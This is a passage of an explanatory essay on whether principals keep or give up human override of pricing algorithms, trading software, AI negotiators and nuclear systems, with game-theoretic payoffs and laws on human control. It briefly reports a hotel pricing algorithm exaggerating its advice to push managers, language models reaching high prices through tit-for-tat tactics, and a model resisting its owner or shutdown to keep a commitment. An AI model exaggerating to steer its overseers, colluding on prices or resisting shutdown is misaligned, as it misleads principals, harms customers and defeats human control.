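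The second experiment covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. Among the affected products, revenue fell by 38%, while profit did not change significantly. Blocking the overrides that the software had rated above the median reduced profits. Huelden and colleagues therefore recommend blocking only the overrides that the software predicts will do badly.

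In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an outside company's algorithm and had to approve every price change. The managers changed the price for a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the algorithm updated its recommendation about four times as often.

The managers' inaction also seems to distort the advice. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the algorithm exaggerates recommended changes by about 20% to get managers to act. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the expected loss from mispricing by only 1% to 2%, while letting the algorithm set prices would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain from delegation would come from changing prices more often. The rest would come equally from removing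 the exaggeration and from processing information at no cost.

These hotel figures come from a model, since the managers never gave up control. They also exclude any benefit managers might provide by helping the algorithm learn. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarizes a model by Maxime Cohen and colleagues in which early overrides can improve what the algorithm learns about demand, while later ones are most useful for correcting its errors. If managers are too biased, their overrides make the results worse.

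The Zalando experiments and the hotel study show how an override affects the quality of a firm's decisions, which is one reason to keep or remove it. They did not measure a separate consideration, whether competitors behave differently when a manager can intervene.

### The cost of an error that nobody can stop

An override is most valuable when a program fails in a way that its owner did not expect. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software but failed to install it on one of its eight servers. Old code on that server began sending orders by mistake. In about 45 minutes, the firm sent millions of orders to the stock market and lost more than $460 million. Within days, it needed investors to rescue it.

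Knight's staff could intervene, but they did not know what was wrong, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working. The power to intervene was not enough without a quick way to halt trading, but if the firm had given up that power, its losses would have continued.

A firm considering locking its algorithm should compare this risk with the benefit. In Brown and MacKay's example, the firm gained 0.39 per period from being unable to change its program. If an error occurred in 1% of periods, the gain would disappear once each error cost 39 more than it would have with an override. That is about 48 times what the firm would earn per period if it could change its program. Most pricing mistakes cost much less, so a shop might reasonably accept the risk. A trading firm like Knight might not, and a state that controls nuclear weapons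 faces a far larger loss.

People do not always use an override. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane during the Iraq war in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to stop the system but trusted it. A rival who knew that operators usually defer to the machine might treat its threats as credible even though an override existed. The principal would then keep much of the commitment but get little protection from the override.

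Legal liability gives owners another reason to stay in control. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards, a small sum compared with the trading loss. Liability matters more when other people suffer the harm, since the owner might otherwise ignore it. But Hammond and colleagues think more work is needed on who is responsible for harm that no single AI system caused. If two locked agents reach a damaging deadlock, each owner can blame the other's agent. Liability also does little to restrain a state preparing for war.

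### Rivalry and speed

Competition pushes principals to give up their overrides sooner. In the division of 10, each principal wants to lock her agent visibly before the other does. Hammond and colleagues call this a "commitment race", a term from Daniel Kokotajlo. A principal in such a race has little time to test her agent or reconsider its instructions. Hammond and colleagues add that in a large network, commitments that a few agents trigger could set off others and do much more damage.

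The need for speed creates pressure to remove human override even when nobody is using AI as a commitment device. Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems that act on their own to have an advantage over those that keep people in the loop. A seller whose manager must approve each price cannot respond in 90 seconds, and a commander who waits for confirmation may lose the chance to intercept a missile.

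People may also gain more from leaving algorithms alone when AI designs them. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had participants write pricing rules for 50-period games and did not let them revise the rules during a game. Prices stayed roughly constant within each game, whereas in the 2025 experiment they fell sharply after the first round when participants had access to an algorithm. The two markets differed in too many other ways to attribute the steadier prices to the ban on revisions.

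Most of the features that Hillenbrand and colleagues copied from commercial software, such as warnings about price wars, raised prices further. When language models wrote the rules instead, reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people did, often by using tit-for-tat strategies. Models without reasoning often undercut each other and reached low prices. A firm that relies on a capable model may therefore lose more by overriding it.

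### Whether anyone has removed an override to influence rivals

None of these firms clearly gave up an override to change what a rival would do. Zalando's managers kept their override, and the case for blocking some of their decisions would be just as strong if competitors never found out. The hotels also kept theirs, and would gain from full delegation mainly because software can change prices more often. Sellers who use repricing tools to avoid rash decisions come closer to commitment, but they are restraining their own impulses, whether or not rivals know about it.

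States provide no clearer example. The Soviet Union never ran its retaliation system fully automatically, and the American proposal is mainly a response to short warning times.

The lack of examples is more informative than it would be for most business practices, because a firm that locked its algorithm to influence competitors would have reason to tell them. But a firm that hopes to raise prices this way also has reason to avoid regulators' attention, and its competitors could learn the rule by watching its prices.

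A rival has little reason to care why the principal cannot step in. If a firm automates pricing to save time, its competitors may start treating its prices as fixed and adjust their own. Restoring the override would then reduce the firm's profit, even though it never meant to commit. The pressure to go without an override may therefore appear first in firms that automated for other reasons and later discovered that they earn more when nobody interferes.

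## Rules that keep people able to intervene

Governments can counter the pressure to remove overrides by requiring every principal to keep one. This requirement has different effects from one principal's decision to stay in control, because it prevents all principals from committing themselves by giving up their overrides.

### What a duty does when it binds everyone

In the division of 10, where an inflexible delegate accepts no less than 7, each principal expects 4.2 in the symmetric equilibrium if nobody can override the delegates. If a rule requires an override that always works, neither principal can hold out for 7, so each gets 5. But if only principal 1 obeys the rule, her rival can still send a delegate that nobody can override, and she will have to accept 3.

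| Who keeps an override | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Only principal 1 | 3 | 7 |

Both principals gain from a rule that binds them both, but each does better by breaking it. A principal who breaks the rule gets 7 instead of 5 if the other obeys, and 4.2 instead of 3 if the other does not. The principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge to obey will not hold unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2. If only one principal obeys, they still avoid an impasse, but the one who obeys gets the lowest payoff, 3.

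Other people may gain or lose too. In the quantity example, owners who could rewrite their managers' contracts at any moment would escape the dilemma. Each firm's profit would rise from 288 to 400, but customers would lose 352. In the price example, the same freedom would lower each firm's profit from 0.84 to 0.75, and customers would gain.

A duty to keep people able to intervene does the most harm where a commitment supports cooperation. Ao and Wu's restricted AI would no longer lead others to cooperate if its user could make it defect, and a conservative central banker would no longer lower inflation if the government could overrule her without penalty. A state that keeps control of its missiles may also find it harder to deter an attack.

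A rule requiring that people be able to stop the delegate defeats threats to act, such as automated retaliation, but not threats to refuse. If principal 1 can only switch off her negotiating agent, she gets the same impasse the agent was threatening. To undo the threat, she must be able to accept the 3 herself.

### Nuclear weapons

The American, British and French governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France make a similar promise of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their nuclear decisions.

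On November 16, 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This commitment covers the decision but not the information leaders base it on. A president who approved a launch because an AI warning system reported an attack would still comply with it.

These are political statements, not treaties, and they don't provide for inspections. They also don't specify when a person must decide. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose the responses in advance and a machine would carry them out, which a government might describe as human control. Keeping a human in the loop also doesn't rule out commitment, because a government could choose an officer like Schelling's zealous military commander for the very reason that he would never hesitate.

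The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 1, 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, goes further by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Assembly cannot compel states to comply, and it asks them to report on their measures only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security."

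According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution and nine against, with 44 abstentions. The nine included the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, as well as Britain and France, whose own policy the resolution cites with approval. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that no nuclear-weapon state supported it.

A government can object to UN oversight and still keep people in charge, so these votes do not show that the states want automated launch systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime." *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that India put human judgment at the center of nuclear decisions in a 2026 disarmament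 statement.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. In November, Mexico's foreign minister said the country was promoting an international initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). At their conference on December 4, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of which has any, called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

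### Other weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Operators must have clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon could therefore comply even if it acted too fast for anyone to stop it.

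No treaty sets a common standard. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons with a view to future negotiations, while five opposed it and eight abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the main talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

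Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed using the UN conference on AI weapons to start negotiating binding rules. Kitson's *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (2026) had reported in October that Russia would not back an immediate ban. The conference ended on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

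The division of 10 suggests why a consensus rule makes agreement difficult. A principal who expects others to restrain themselves anyway does best by staying out of the agreement. In Geneva, where decisions require consensus, she can also block a rule that would bind her.

### Civilian AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. Providers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

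The Act was originally to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Lawmakers wrote Article 14 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to weaken threats. It covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where the people affected are usually not rivals whom the principal wants to influence. Ordinary retail pricing is not on the high-risk list, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 therefore does not apply in most of the settings where a principal might gain from having no override.

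Companies can also write such duties into their models' instructions and training. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than break the rules. This would stop a model from resisting its owner to preserve a commitment. But if an agent is told to accept no less than 7, failing the task means reaching an impasse, which the code allows, so the code would not weaken the agent's threat to refuse. A company can also revise its code, and rivals' models need not follow it.

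### Pricing software

American antitrust law has trouble dealing with commitment because it requires an agreement. Chen (2026) explains in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* that the main federal statute prohibits a "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts have long allowed firms to coordinate tacitly, by watching and responding to one another. European law likewise requires an agreement or a "concerted practice."

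The law can apply to software that several competitors share. The Justice Department and eight state attorneys general sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for allegedly helping landlords coordinate. In November 2025, the department agreed to settle its claims against the company.

Recent state laws follow the same approach. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, targets pricing software that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It prohibits using such software as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing others to adopt its prices. A 2025 New York law restricts landlords from following rent recommendations from software that combines data from several owners. Neither law targets a retailer that writes its own program and reads its rivals' public prices.

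Yet in Brown and MacKay's model, one such retailer is enough to raise every price without any agreement. MacKay and Weinstein therefore argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that antitrust law cannot solve the problem. They propose regulating how often firms change their prices or barring pricing programs from using rivals' prices. Chen similarly wants regulators to treat commitment as a feature of the software's design instead of searching for collusion.

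The earlier example shows what each remedy could achieve. Without a rule, the firm's program reacts instantly and the firm cannot change it.

| Rule | Firm's price | Rival's price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 2.15 | 0.97 |
| The program may not react before the rival can reprice | 1.14 | 1.05 | 2.11 |
| The program may not use the rival's price | 1.14 | 1.05 | 2.11 |
| The owner can change the program at any time | 1.05 | 1.14 | 2.11 |

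With no program, consumer surplus would be 2.25, so each rule restores about nine-tenths of what customers lose. The last row assumes that the owner would use her freedom to undercut the rival. If she never changed the program, the rival might keep treating it as fixed, and prices would stay high. The other two rules do not depend on what she would do.

These rules have their own drawbacks. A limit on how often firms can change prices also delays price cuts when costs fall. A ban on using rivals' prices would not always keep prices low, since Baek and colleagues found that programs that ignore competitors can gradually reach the monopoly price. If the ban applied to only some sellers, it might raise prices, as seems to have happened when Coles lost its rivals' data.

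### Checking that someone can step in

An inspector can test an override by asking the operator to stop the system. But the test does not show that anyone would use the override in a real emergency, or that the owner will not disconnect it the next day. A government could also show inspectors one launch system and rely on another. It would have good reason to refuse inspection altogether, because an enemy who learned how to halt retaliation could more easily disable the system.

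A state has less reason to break these rules secretly when it wants to make a threat. If it removes its override to frighten an enemy, it has to convince the enemy that it has done so, which makes the removal harder to hide from everyone else.

Principals may more often practice the opposite deception, keeping an override as the rule requires but telling rivals that they have none. A public rule makes this bluff less convincing. If every company had to have someone who could change its AI negotiator's offers, a supplier told that nobody could would know that the company was either lying or breaking the law. The rule could also require the agent to tell people how to reach that person, which would stop an institution from hiding its appeals process.

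Regulators can check some rules for pricing software from outside the firm. Brown and MacKay worked out how quickly online retailers reprice from their public prices alone, so a regulator could enforce a limit on repricing speed in the same way. A ban on using rivals' prices is harder to enforce, because two sellers' prices may move together when their costs do. A duty to keep an override is harder still, because a program that its owner chooses to leave alone looks the same from outside as one that its owner cannot change.

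Even a working override may go unused if operators defer to the machine. Inserting errors without warning can test whether operators catch them. This is better than counting interventions, since a low count could mean that the machine is reliable or that nobody is paying attention. A rule that produced only half-reliable overrides could leave both principals in the division of 10 worse off than no rule.

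Weak detection also requires heavier penalties. If regulators caught every violation, a penalty slightly above 2 would make both principals obey. If they caught one in five, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the total amount the principals are bargaining over.

### Do such rules bind only the cautious?

Critics can point out that the parties most likely to obey such rules are the least likely to remove an override anyway. The Geneva talks let any state block a treaty, and the states with nuclear weapons stayed away from the conference that asked them to keep control. A government that obeys while its rival automates might have to back down in a crisis, like the principal who gets a payoff of only 3.

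This objection is weaker when an override protects its owner from serious accidents. In the earlier illustration, a state was safer with people in control of retaliation than with a machine. If the enemy automated, the state would still be safer with people in control, provided the enemy's false alarms added the same risk whether people or a machine controlled the state's retaliation. The state would therefore not need the enemy to obey the same rule.

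A rule can still be useful to such a state. Its leaders might be tempted to automate in a crisis for fear that the enemy already had, and mutual pledges could reduce that fear. A domestic law could also slow them down, much as a central bank's legal independence delays a government that wants surprise inflation. Officers and engineers who opposed removing the override could appeal to the law.

These benefits depend on how much danger the state believes it faces. With the illustration's other assumptions unchanged, a machine that prevented two-fifths of deliberate attacks would lower the total risk only if the chance of such an attack under human control exceeded about 1.1% a year. A government that believed the chance was higher than that might break its pledge, and without inspections its enemies would have little warning.
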